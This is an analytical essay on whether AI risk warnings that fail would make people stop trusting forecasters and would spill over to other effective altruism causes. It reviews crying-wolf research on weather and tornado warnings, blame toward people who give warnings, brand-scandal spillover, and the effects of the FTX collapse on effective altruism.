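People on both sides could reduce these arguments by agreeing beforehand on what would show a warning to be wrong. One forum member has tried this with *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one (that open-source models would fade) as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

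The same could be done for the three kinds of forecast.

| Forecast | What would count against it | What people would have to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027 | No such system by the end of 2027 | Who decides, and how big a deliberate slowdown would cancel the forecast |
| More capable AI agents will act against their makers' wishes | Several generations of stronger agents with no serious incident | Whether independent testers get enough access to find incidents |
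| Superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone | Such systems in wide use for years with people still in control | How capable the systems must be, and how many years is enough |

The middle column wouldn't include a disappointing product launch or a forecaster's change of mind. The third test will never happen if AI progress stalls permanently or governments ban superintelligence.

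The last column is urgent for the first forecast, because Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody would substantially and deliberately slow AI down, yet they also want the industry to pause. If the industry partly pauses in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, they can say their condition wasn't met, and critics can call that an excuse. Both sides could agree on how long a pause, by how many companies, would cancel the forecast now rather than in 2028, when each will know which answer suits it.

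## Whether false alarms make people stop listening

When a forecast proves wrong, people might overlook the mistake or ignore whatever the forecaster says next, even if everyone agreed in advance on what would show it to be wrong. Psychologists and disaster researchers have studied this for decades, mostly with warnings of electric shocks, icy roads and tornadoes. They have found a crying-wolf effect often enough to take it seriously, but it is weaker and less consistent than the fable implies.

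The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the best-known early experiments on false alarms, which he described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Signs of fear such as a faster heartbeat were weaker the second time, and Breznitz concluded that the false alarm had made the next threat less credible. But people may fear any repeated threat less, even if they still believe it. The volunteers also had no precaution to take, so their heartbeats are weak evidence of whether they would have taken one.

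In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss and colleagues gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their responses to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were real, they answered roughly a quarter of them. Someone who does this without knowing which alarms are real will miss about three-quarters of the real ones. In other laboratory experiments, most participants ignored many of the alarms when no more than half were real. This happened much less when participants had information about whether an alarm was valid, but that remedy isn't available for AI warnings because nobody can look up whether one is valid.

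### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, ran a controlled experiment on weather warnings, described in detail in LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting is worth the cost whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20%.

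A computer program advised the students to salt the roads whenever the chance of freezing reached a set threshold, which LeClerc varied between students at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. He recruited 388 people and analysed 354, after removing those who didn't seem to be taking the task seriously. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
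|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that people followed the advice no more closely than if they had never received it.

Trust rose by 0.43 points as the share of false alarms fell from 68% to 53%. That is a little under half a standard deviation, conventionally a moderate effect. Compliance, however, was highest in the middle two groups and lowest in the group with the fewest false alarms. People in that group said they trusted the forecasts most but acted as if they had received no advice, probably because 11 of the 18 freezes had come without a warning. A forecaster with fixed skill can only give fewer false alarms by missing more real dangers, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of false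 alarms from those of missed dangers.

Half of the people who got advice were also shown the probability of freezing each night, which helped more than cutting false alarms did. Among people whose program used the correct 20% threshold, seeing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved the average decision by about $59 a night. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, but the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Across all four thresholds, trust rose by only 0.25 points, but that gain was statistically significant. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% without showing the probability had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

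LeClerc's participants were students with an average age of 19, playing for a few dollars. The range of false alarm rates was also narrow. If someone gives well-founded warnings of a 5% chance of disaster, no disaster will follow 95% of the time, but the highest false alarm rate in any of LeClerc's groups was only 68%.

### The tornado studies

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which gives researchers many real cases to study. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, after accounting for how strong the tornadoes were, how often they struck and how much warning people got. If false alarms caused the difference,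 some people died because earlier false alarms had made them less likely to heed warnings.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, suggested how false alarms might make people stop listening. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning. When the team matched the answers to the service's records, they found that people's opinions of the system's accuracy depended partly on the errors they had experienced.

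Lim, Liu and Egnoto came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They surveyed 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016 and matched their answers to five years of tornado warnings in their counties. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure was about 87%. About 30% lived in counties where no warning in those five years had been followed by a tornado. People's guesses had almost no correlation with the true rates (about 0.01).

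The actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they had taken action, such as going to a safe place, after a past warning. Judging by the published standard errors, a rate one standard deviation higher would have changed the odds of acting by between an 8% fall and a 24% rise. That range is consistent with a small crying-wolf effect but not a large one, so the finding isn't just a result of too little data.

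The false alarm rate that people *perceived* did predict whether they acted. Someone who thought false alarms were 10 percentage points more common had about 8% higher odds of having acted, which Lim and colleagues found puzzling. One possible explanation is that people who follow the weather closely are more likely both to take shelter and to notice when no tornado comes.

Other survey results conflict as well. Lim and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Trainor and colleagues, who surveyed 804 people in counties that had tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false alarm rates took less protective action, even though their guesses about the rate were also unrelated to the actual rate.

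| Study | How it measured false alarms | How it measured the response | What happened with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Local records | Deaths and injuries | More of both |
| Trainor and colleagues | County records | Action people reported | Less action |
| Lim and colleagues | County records | Action people reported | No clear change |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy, covering misses too | Intended response to an imagined warning | Less trust and weaker intentions |
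| Jauernic and van den Broeke | Perceived rate | Likelihood of sheltering | Less sheltering |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived rate | Action people reported | More action |

Some of this disagreement comes from what the studies measured. If people have almost no idea how often their local warnings are wrong, the local rate seems unlikely to keep them out of the cellar, though they could grow tired of sirens without knowing the percentage. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as weaker houses or slower ambulances, and unlike LeClerc, Simmons and Sutter couldn't assign false alarms at random.

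Their outcome, however, is harder to fake than questionnaire answers, since people may misremember what they did or give the answer that sounds responsible. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, while 44% said it would make them more critical of future warnings. Yet 868 respondents said one reason they had ignored a warning was that they hadn't been in danger in the past, nearly twice as many as the 459 who said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate. That looks rather like a cry-wolf effect, despite what people said about how they would respond to the next warning.

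They also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Some people include a warning about a tornado that passed through the next town, and others think the term means a siren that went off by accident.

The disagreement affects when forecasters should issue warnings. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are unsure about a tornado to issue the warning. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that there was merit in reducing false alarms, although forecasters' higher threshold for issuing warnings made them more likely to miss some tornadoes.

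Even if Simmons is right, false alarms are only one of many reasons people ignore warnings. In Lim and colleagues' models, false alarms, perceived accuracy and demographics together explained less than 20% of the variation in whether people acted. LeClerc notes that when Hurricane Ike approached Texas in 2008, 40% of residents stayed despite a mandatory evacuation order and a warning of "certain death".

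In a study of 495 alerts warning air traffic controllers of possible collisions, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored the real ones. They could see the aircraft on their own screens and judge for themselves, whereas most people who hear a tornado siren or an AI warning have little other information to judge it by.

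### Blame, expected and received

The crying-wolf studies concern people who hear warnings, whereas Caviola and colleagues mainly studied people who give them. Their ten studies found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters. They measured observers' judgements too, but most of the studies are about the blame that warners expect.

In one of these, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a deadly virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, and the money would be wasted if no virus came. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. Their concern about blame averaged 4.12 when named and 2.90 when anonymous. So fear of blame made people less willing to warn, but even the public average was slightly on the side of warning.

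Another study separated the probability of a disaster from its expected harm. Some of its 539 participants imagined warning of a storm with a 99% chance of killing a million people, and others imagined warning of one with a 1% chance of killing 100 million. The expected number of deaths is about the same, but people feared more blame for warning of the unlikely storm and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to do it anonymously. A sample of 381 people in China was even more willing to pay for anonymity. In a similar study of financial losses, 498 elected local officials in the United States also favoured anonymity more when the loss was unlikely but severe.

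Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences to imagine warning the public and the government about risks from AI. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but severe risk (an average of 3.56) than for warning of a likely but moderate one (2.96). This is the closest thing to an experiment on AI warnings, but it measured only the reactions that researchers expect.

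At least two of the ten studies looked at what observers think. In one, people judged a decision to warn as less justified when the disaster didn't happen, even though the warner had the same information either way. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and even a sample of judges and lawyers showed it. In the other study, when the disaster didn't happen, observers blamed the warner less and trusted them more if the warner had said how likely it was.

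The judges' and lawyers' assessments provide some direct support for the claim that audiences will treat AI warnings that don't come true unfairly. But they were assessing an imaginary stranger who had caused them no loss, and someone who judges one decision unfavourably may still listen next time. People who give warnings may also expect more blame than they would get.

Fear of blame can change which warnings the public hears. In a simulation by the same team, people who think a disaster very likely, or who care least about their reputation, speak first and make it easier for others to follow. People with low estimates, who would have the least to retract, speak later or not at all. A movement's most visible AI warnings may therefore be more confident than its members are on average, and confident warnings lose the most trust when they fail.

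### Forecasts that take decades to fail

Environmental predictions resemble AI warnings more closely than tornado sirens do, because some of them concern the collapse of civilisation and span decades. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to about 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the forecast dates had passed without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty.

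They point out that a forecast of an apocalypse is strange to evaluate. An apocalypse has never happened, and if one did, few people would be left to see that the forecast was right. Audiences can therefore only ever see such forecasts fail. The same is true of warnings that AI will cause human extinction, but not of forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts mentioning uncertainty were less visible online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than others did, so the most visible forecasters tended to be less qualified. Like the fear of blame, this makes the most confident warnings more prominent.

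However, they counted forecasts and measured how widely each appeared online. They did not test whether people who had heard a failed forecast in 1990 were less inclined to believe climate scientists in 2020. Their worry that failed forecasts damage the credibility of climate science is reasonable, but their data don't establish it. No one seems to have published an experiment in which people hear an AI warning, learn that it failed, and then decide whether to trust the forecaster again.

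There is somewhat better evidence about forecasts that change before they come due, as the *AI 2027* team's estimates have several times. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) is about such changes. In research on weather forecasts that Burgeno and Joslyn published in 2020, people trusted a forecaster somewhat less when successive forecasts disagreed, but inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency did. That favours revising a timeline as soon as the evidence changes over defending the old one to look consistent. However, the participants saw plain numbers, without news coverage describing the revision as a postponed catastrophe.

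### From weather to AI

A failed AI warning would differ from a false tornado alarm in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction.

Weather warnings come repeatedly. LeClerc's students could learn from 60 nights, and some counties in the southeastern survey had years of warnings without a tornado. AI warnings are mostly about one unprecedented event, so people can't work out a false-alarm rate. This might protect the forecasters, because they won't have a long list of failures. But LeClerc describes research showing that people judge a rare event less likely when they learn about it from repeated experience than when they only read its probability. People first learn of AI risk by reading about it, but each quiet year gives them a little more experience of nothing happening, so they may begin to discount the danger without ever deciding that a forecast was false.

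People also learn within hours whether a tornado warning was right. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a resident of Carnation, Washington, who prepared for a flood from a dam in July 2020 after hearing a siren that normally sounded only for weekly tests. She could soon see that the water wasn't coming. With AI, people may still be arguing ten years later about what happened. Even for tornadoes, people's beliefs about false alarms had almost no connection with the records, so their beliefs about AI forecasts will probably depend more on headlines and on whom they already trust.

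The effect of false alarms also depends on who issues them. Americans who stop believing the National Weather Service still need tornado forecasts and have few other places to get them. Someone who tires of AI forecasters can stop reading them or switch to a critic who says the danger was always imaginary. The Weather Service is also a public agency with a good deal of trust to lose, whereas many people have never heard of the AI forecasters and so have no trust in them to lose.

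How much people lose by taking a precaution may matter even more. The southeastern residents mostly felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than they had felt during the warning. But they had lost perhaps half an hour. People would be less likely to feel relieved if governments had delayed useful medicines for years because of an AI warning. LeClerc's students, who paid $1,000 in pretend money for each unnecessary treatment, showed the effect more clearly, though he didn't vary the price to see whether it mattered.

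Medical screening is a partial comparison, because years may pass between screenings. In a 2003 study by Kahn and Luce, women who imagined a false positive on a mammogram reported less trust and thought they would be more likely to delay their next one. But they too were only imagining it, and a woman who gets a false alarm can usually find out within weeks that she doesn't have cancer.

The comparison suggests that people who have clearly heard an AI warning, and clearly judged it wrong, will probably trust that forecaster somewhat less about AI. The road-salting experiment and most of the tornado surveys suggest that a single failure wouldn't make people stop listening altogether. None of these studies tested whether people who lost faith in a weather forecaster also trusted, say, the fire brigade less, so they can't show whether distrust of AI forecasters would make people trust a malaria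 charity less.

### Wording a warning

The best-supported advice is to state the probability of the disaster. Doing so raised compliance and improved decisions in the road-salting experiment, and it reduced blame after a false alarm in the study by Caviola and colleagues. It also makes later accusations easier to answer, because a forecaster who said 10% can point to that number.

But people may not act on a low probability. In earlier versions of the road-salting task, LeClerc found that when the chance of freezing was about 17–23%, just high enough to make salting worthwhile given the penalty, people who saw the probability salted less than people who saw only a predicted temperature. They apparently thought a one-in-five chance was too small to spend money on. An AI researcher who says "5%" may likewise keep the audience's trust without persuading them to act.

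One remedy is to give a probability along with the recommendation. In an economics experiment where people decided whether to pay for protection, a recommendation to act without a probability became less effective because its false certainty exposed it to the crying-wolf effect. Probabilities alone were better at getting people to act, while recommendations alone were better at getting them to leave things as they were. Giving both kept most of the benefits of each. A follow-up found little evidence that explaining how the risk led to the recommendation could replace the probability. For AI, this would mean saying something like "We think there is a 10% chance of this, and that is enough to justify independent safety tests."

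LeClerc considers another way to make a small risk feel important: comparing it with the usual risk. By one estimate he cites, a smoker's chance of lung cancer is only about 1.25%, but that seems more serious next to a non-smoker's 0.22%. Such comparisons can also be too persuasive and lead people to take precautions they don't need. They are of little use for extinction by AI, because there is no normal rate to compare it with. Someone warning of AI-assisted cyberattacks could use them, since ordinary cyberattacks are common.

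The advice to explain failed forecasts has less evidence behind it. Ripberger and colleagues found that people's opinion of a warning system depends on what they know as well as on the errors they experience, and the surveys show that people disagree about what a false alarm is. An explanation might therefore change what they count as a failure. For example, if a government stopped the release of a dangerous system, forecasters could publish the test results that led to the decision. But neither finding shows that an explanation restores trust once somebody has decided that a forecast was wrong. Joslyn and LeClerc reported in 2012 that trust stayed lower after inaccurate forecasts even when later ones improved. An explanation given in advance, such as "a long pause by the leading companies would cancel this forecast", will probably sound less like an excuse than one given afterwards.

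Giving a single date is risky because the forecast can look completely wrong once that year has passed. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. If it hasn't arrived by 2031, the forecaster can fairly point out that they said it probably wouldn't. But if the headline says "AGI by 2030", most readers will never see those probabilities. No experiment has compared single dates with probability ranges in AI forecasts, but the history of *AI 2027* suggests that a year in the title gets far more attention than whatever the text says about uncertainty.

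Forecasters can still give dates. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that scientists make smaller, shorter-term predictions more often and state their uncertainty, so that people can learn how reliable the scientists are before being asked to believe their bigger predictions. AI forecasters could make such predictions about next year's systems. Some of these will fail too, but nobody will have made major career or government decisions because of them.

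## Whether distrust of one cause reaches the others

Research on scandals bears more directly on the main question than research on tornado sirens, because it examines how a scandal involving one product, company or charity affects others. Marketing and management scholars have studied this for decades. They have found that blame does spread, but mostly between things that people already associate with each other and suspect of the same fault.

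### Cars with the same badge

In the 1980s some owners of the Audi 5000 said their cars sped out of control, and the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast their complaints twice. Sullivan (1990), in *Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products*, developed a way to measure how news about one product changes demand for others with the same brand name, and found that the 5000's troubles reduced demand for other Audis. Monga and John (2008) describe the damage to those models as lasting many years. Good news spread too, since other Jaguars benefited when the company brought out its first major model change in seventeen years.

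Government investigations later cleared Audi, according to Adweek, but the company's image never quite recovered. The alleged fault had also led buyers to avoid Audi models that nobody had accused of having it. An AI warning could likewise damage other causes even if it was not mistaken.

However, one company designed and built all the Audis, so a driver who believed the stories about the 5000 had a sensible reason to worry about the other models. Whether bed nets work does not depend on whether AI forecasts are right. The Audi case is therefore a better guide to what might happen to Giving What We Can, which presents itself as part of effective altruism, than to a malaria charity that never mentions the movement.

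How typical the failure seems also matters. In an experiment, Loken and John (1993), in *Diluting Brand Beliefs*, found that a new product that clashed with people's beliefs about a brand could weaken those beliefs. This was less likely when people thought the product was not typical of the brand and had that in mind as they judged it. The results were the same whether or not the brand already sold that kind of product.

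The difference between AI and malaria work might not be enough to protect effective altruism's reputation from a failed AI forecast. It would help more if people saw AI forecasts as an odd sideline of the movement. Someone who knows the movement through GiveWell might well see them that way, but a student who discovered it through 80,000 Hours probably wouldn't.

### When a scandal reflects on a rival

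Blame can also reach organisations that share neither a name nor an owner. *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on when one brand's scandal lowers people's opinion of its competitors or of the whole product category. *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (Arway, 2019), a master's thesis that set out to replicate that work, explains that a scandal spreads to a competitor only if people think of the competitor when they hear about the scandal and believe they can learn something about the competitor from it. If they hear that McDonald's sold contaminated beef, for example, they may think of another burger chain and assume that it buys similar meat.

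A failed AI forecast would hurt a malaria charity only if donors connected the two and then took bad forecasting about AI as evidence of bad research on malaria. Hardly anyone reading about a missed date for AGI will think of bed nets unless the article mentions effective altruism. The second step is most plausible for donors who trusted both the forecasts and the malaria research because they believed in the movement's general judgement.

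Research on car recalls found much the same pattern in sales. The American Marketing Association's digest of it, *Brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017), reports that a 1% rise in expressed concern about a rival's cars cost a carmaker about $3.8 million a month in revenue. The damage was more likely to spread between cars from the same country or with the same nameplate. The digest advises companies not to invite comparisons when a similar company is in trouble, and warns that apologetic advertising can draw more attention to the crisis. A malaria charity that publicly distanced itself from AI forecasters might therefore tell many of its donors about a connection they had never heard of.

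Competitors sometimes gain from a scandal. Arway describes how angry customers deleted Uber's app in 2017 and moved to its rival Lyft, after Uber seemed to undermine a taxi drivers' protest against President Trump's immigration ban. Whether a competitor gains can depend on its nationality. When American consumers learned of a moral failing at a Japanese or German brand, they became less inclined to buy other brands from the same country but more inclined to buy American ones.

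Donors may behave like this as well. Suppose someone gives $500 a year to AI safety and $500 to malaria charities. After a failed forecast, they lose some enthusiasm for the movement and cut their total giving to $700, but send all of it to the malaria charities. The movement loses $300, while the malaria charities gain $200. Anyone who measured only the movement's total income would conclude that distrust had spread, when the donor had come to prefer malaria charities to AI safety.

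### After Bhopal

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), provide the best evidence on how spillover changes over time. They followed 735 companies with chemical operations in the United States from 1980 to 2000 and examined 92 accidents that injured or killed people. For the five days after each accident, they compared other companies' share prices with the prices they would have expected from the market as a whole.

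In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King left this accident out of the 92 they studied because it was so extreme, but used it to divide the study period. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same narrow branch of the industry about 0.3% of their share price. In the five years after Bhopal, the average loss per accident was about 1.1%. The loss became negligible after 1989, when the industry introduced Responsible Care, a programme that committed companies to explaining their risks to people living near their plants.

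The figure for the early years is uncertain because only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal. Investors may also have expected stricter laws and more expensive insurance for everyone, which can hurt even a company they trust completely. But the pattern fits what managers said at the time. A vice-president of Dow Chemical recalled learning that even a company with the best safety record in the world would suffer if another company had an accident.

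When a member of Responsible Care had an accident, the rest of the industry suffered less than when a non-member had one, but joining did not protect a company from other companies' accidents. Earlier research had found that members did not reduce their pollution any faster than non-members, so better performance probably wasn't the reason. Barnett and King suggest that people already knew more about members' plants, so an accident at one of them gave people less new information about the industry.

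If charities resemble chemical companies in this respect, malaria charities would gain more from AI forecasters explaining their uncertainty in advance than from any precautions of their own. This is a large extrapolation from a study of share prices, but it fits Caviola and colleagues' finding that observers blame people less for a false alarm if their warning stated a probability.

Bhopal also suggests how FTX could make a failed AI warning more damaging. After a crisis leads people to see several organisations as one group, they may judge all of them by a later mistake at any one. A journalist who had never heard of effective altruism before FTX collapsed in November 2022 can now connect a failed AI warning to the movement as a whole.

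### Oxfam and public trust in charities

In February 2018, *The Times* reported that Oxfam staff had paid for sex while working in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. Within two weeks, about 7,000 people had cancelled their regular donations to Oxfam.

Trust in other charities seems to have changed much less. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, regularly asks the public to rate their trust in charities from 0 to 10. The average was 5.7 in 2016, 5.5 in 2018 and 6.2 in 2020. Trust had fallen much more before the Oxfam scandal, from 6.7 in 2014 to 5.7 in 2016. In 2015 newspapers had revealed that many large charities pestered elderly donors for money, and Kids Company, a well-known children's charity, had collapsed.

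Roehm and Tybout's theory would predict this. People who learn that several charities hound pensioners by telephone may reasonably suspect the rest, but misconduct by a few Oxfam workers in Haiti is little reason to distrust a local hospice. However, these surveys were two years apart, and other events could have moved the averages. They also measured trust, which may fall without any change in donations. The Oxfam case makes it plausible that donors can punish one charity and keep supporting others, but showing that they did would require records of what the same people gave before and after the scandal.

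### What happened after FTX

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had publicly promoted effective altruism, so the collapse tested whether damage to the movement's reputation would reach causes unrelated to cryptocurrency. In autumn 2023 a member of the movement's forum compiled the figures its organisations had published.

| Measure | Before the collapse | In 2023 |
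|---|---|---|
| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 level | about 70% lower |
| Money given through EA Funds, January to August | 2022 level | 35% lower |
| Monthly number of donors to EA Funds | higher every month than a year earlier | about 10% lower at first, about 20% lower by September |
| Subscribers to the movement's newsletter | about 289 gained a month | about 153 lost a month |

The fall in pledges is the most relevant figure, because people who take the pledge can give to many kinds of effective charities. EA Funds also lets people give to several causes, including animal welfare. Neither the pledge figure nor the EA Funds figure shows which cause lost the money, and someone who decided against a public pledge in 2023 could still have given to a malaria charity.

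The total for EA Funds also depends heavily on a few big gifts. Adding September reduces the fall from 35% to 23%, because the fund that supports the movement's infrastructure received $432,000 that month, almost as much as in the previous eight months combined. The number of donors is a better guide to what ordinary supporters did. It usually rose by about 36% between November and December, when many people make their yearly donations, but in 2022 it rose by only 6%.

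Donation figures for GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators over the same months would be a better test, since neither uses the movement's name. The forum member listed donations through both among the data still missing. GiveWell's total income would be a poor substitute, because a single decision by Good Ventures can outweigh thousands of small donors. Comparing GiveWell donors who came through effective altruism with those who found it through a newspaper or a friend would be more useful. If only the first group gave less after November 2022, the scandal would be a likely cause.

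### Other reasons for the fall

Around the same time, in 2022, technology shares lost about a third of their value and cryptocurrencies lost more, so many of the movement's supporters had less to give. These losses can't be the whole explanation, since technology shares recovered much of the loss in 2023 while pledges stayed low. The end of the FTX Foundation also removed money that could have paid for recruitment. A newsletter's subscriber count doesn't show whether readers left in disgust or fewer joined because nobody was paying for advertisements.

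Part of the fall in web traffic after the collapse was a return to normal. The movement's home page had been getting 10,000 to 20,000 views a month, but it got about 50,000 in October 2022, after MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* that August with a great deal of publicity. Visits to the introductory page were already lower in June 2022 than in February, although they later reached their lowest level since 2017.

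Giving What We Can's figures for January 2023 were about 80% below those for January 2022, but the organisation hadn't run its usual new-year pledge drive. Excluding January, the fall was still about 70%. In the same months, ChatGPT made AI risk a common topic of conversation, which should have brought the movement more interest. One commenter compared the movement to a company whose shares stay flat while the rest of its industry booms. If that comparison is right, the raw figures understate the damage.

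80,000 Hours did better, with no large effect overall in its figures, although website visits, newsletter sign-ups and applications for advice dipped in the first half of 2023. One of its staff thought this was partly because it had the movement's biggest outreach team, with three full-time employees. She also argued that many of the falls elsewhere looked like a return to ordinary growth after an exceptional year. The forum member disagreed, because some of the longest-running measures had stopped growing or started to shrink after years of steady increases.

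FTX's collapse probably drove supporters away from the movement, and the sudden break in December's donations is hard to explain otherwise. But a 70% fall in pledges overstates the effect of reputation alone. The collapse is also an imperfect model of one cause damaging another. People associated Bankman-Fried's fraud with effective altruism as a whole, whereas a failed AI forecast would have to discredit AI work before it could discredit the movement.

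### Insiders noticed more than outsiders

Surveys from the same period look much less alarming. Among university students surveyed between November 2022 and February 2023, 233 had come across effective altruism. In one published count, 13 of them (about 6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In another, which includes indirect references, 18 did (about 8%).

Both figures may underestimate how many students thought worse of the movement because of FTX. The researchers asked what effective altruism meant and where people had first heard of it. Someone who learned about the movement from a friend in 2020 and lost respect for it in 2022 could have answered both questions truthfully without mentioning the scandal.

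In a December 2022 survey of the effective altruism community, 30% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures, and 38% said the FTX crisis had made them less likely to associate with effective altruism. Among the 951 respondents who rated their satisfaction with the movement before and after the crisis, 43% gave a lower score afterward and 4% gave a higher one. Most of those whose scores fell lowered them by one point out of ten.

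The two sets of results are compatible. A person has to know about Giving What We Can before deciding not to take its pledge, and people who know about it are far more likely than the average student to have followed the scandal. Pledges could therefore fall steeply while most of the public remained unaware of any reason to be angry. A failed AI forecast would probably also do most of its damage among members and people close to joining.

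### Who could connect AI with malaria charities

Rethink Priorities has the best figures on how many people could connect AI risk warnings with effective altruism's other causes. It surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 for the second wave of its Pulse project. It estimated that 12% would say they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. When asked to explain effective altruism, only 1–2% showed some real knowledge of it.

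They recognised some names far more often than others.

| Name | American adults who said they had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | 63% |
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Gates Foundation | 59% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| FTX | 16% |
| GiveWell | 6% |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 4% |
| Giving What We Can | under 3% |
| 80,000 Hours | about 1% |

Many more Americans had heard of OpenAI than of any organisation that might ask them for a donation on the movement's behalf. If they became cynical about AI forecasts, they would probably distrust the technology companies, and most couldn't extend that distrust to GiveWell because they had never heard of it.

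Among the few who understood effective altruism, 65–70% had a positive view of it and 20–28% a negative one. Those who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. This is the clearest sign in the survey that a scandal may have damaged the movement's reputation. But people who know about FTX may differ in other ways, for instance by reading more news about finance and technology. The comparison also rests on few people, since 1% of 5,600 is only 56. In the previous wave, *Pulse 2024*, 51% of those with the clearest understanding were positive and 38% negative. The researchers could not tell whether opinion had improved since then or the samples merely differed.

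Everyone else read a short description of the movement, which said it mostly supports work on global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. Of these, 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. Support was slightly lower than in 2024, particularly among Republicans. So listing AI beside poverty and farm animals puts few people off, at least when the AI warnings have not publicly failed.

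No later wave of the survey seems to have appeared. *Should farmed animal donation appeals de-emphasize diet change?* (Jamie E and Moss, January 2026) still used the 2025 answers. Opinions may have changed since then because AI has been in the news much more. The share of Americans who had heard of FTX fell by three percentage points between the first two waves, so the memory of that scandal may be fading as attention to AI grows.

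### Small audiences that matter more

National averages understate how many of the people whose opinion would matter most know of effective altruism. People with higher incomes and more education were more likely to know of it, and knowledge was highest between the ages of 25 and 45. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know of it. Among people who had been to university, those from a group of elite universities knew of it more often. The movement recruits from these groups, and many of its future large donors will belong to them.

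Existing donors differ in how much they know about the links between causes. Someone who gives through EA Funds has seen the movement's name on the page, whereas someone who gives directly to a malaria charity may not have. A very large donor almost certainly knows about the links and probably has an adviser who can explain how the organisations are related. The donors who contribute most of the money are therefore the most likely to associate the causes with each other, but also the best able to judge each one on its own evidence. Monga and John also note that bad publicity doesn't always harm a brand, particularly among people who already have strong attitudes to it. A donor who has supported malaria charities for fifteen years should therefore be harder to put off than one who started last month.

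Students on most campuses do not seem to have held FTX against their local groups. In a May 2023 survey, few organisers of university groups were worried about how other students saw them. But the organisers were reporting impressions, and students who disliked the movement might have stayed away.

Journalists and officials are harder to study because a survey of the general public includes so few of them. After FTX, one forum reader suggested surveying people in the technology industry, AI researchers and academics at leading universities, and guessed that their opinion of effective altruism might be much lower than the public's. The person who replied for the Centre for Effective Altruism knew of no plans to do so at the time. Even a few journalists could affect public opinion by telling readers how the causes are connected. In early 2022, only one of the 19 most common Google searches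 related to effective altruism was clearly negative. By the summer of 2023, eight of 19 were, including "effective altruism cult" and four about FTX. An article that presents AI warnings, FTX and bed nets as products of one strange movement could be enough to make readers think worse of malaria charities, even if it never argues that those charities are bad.

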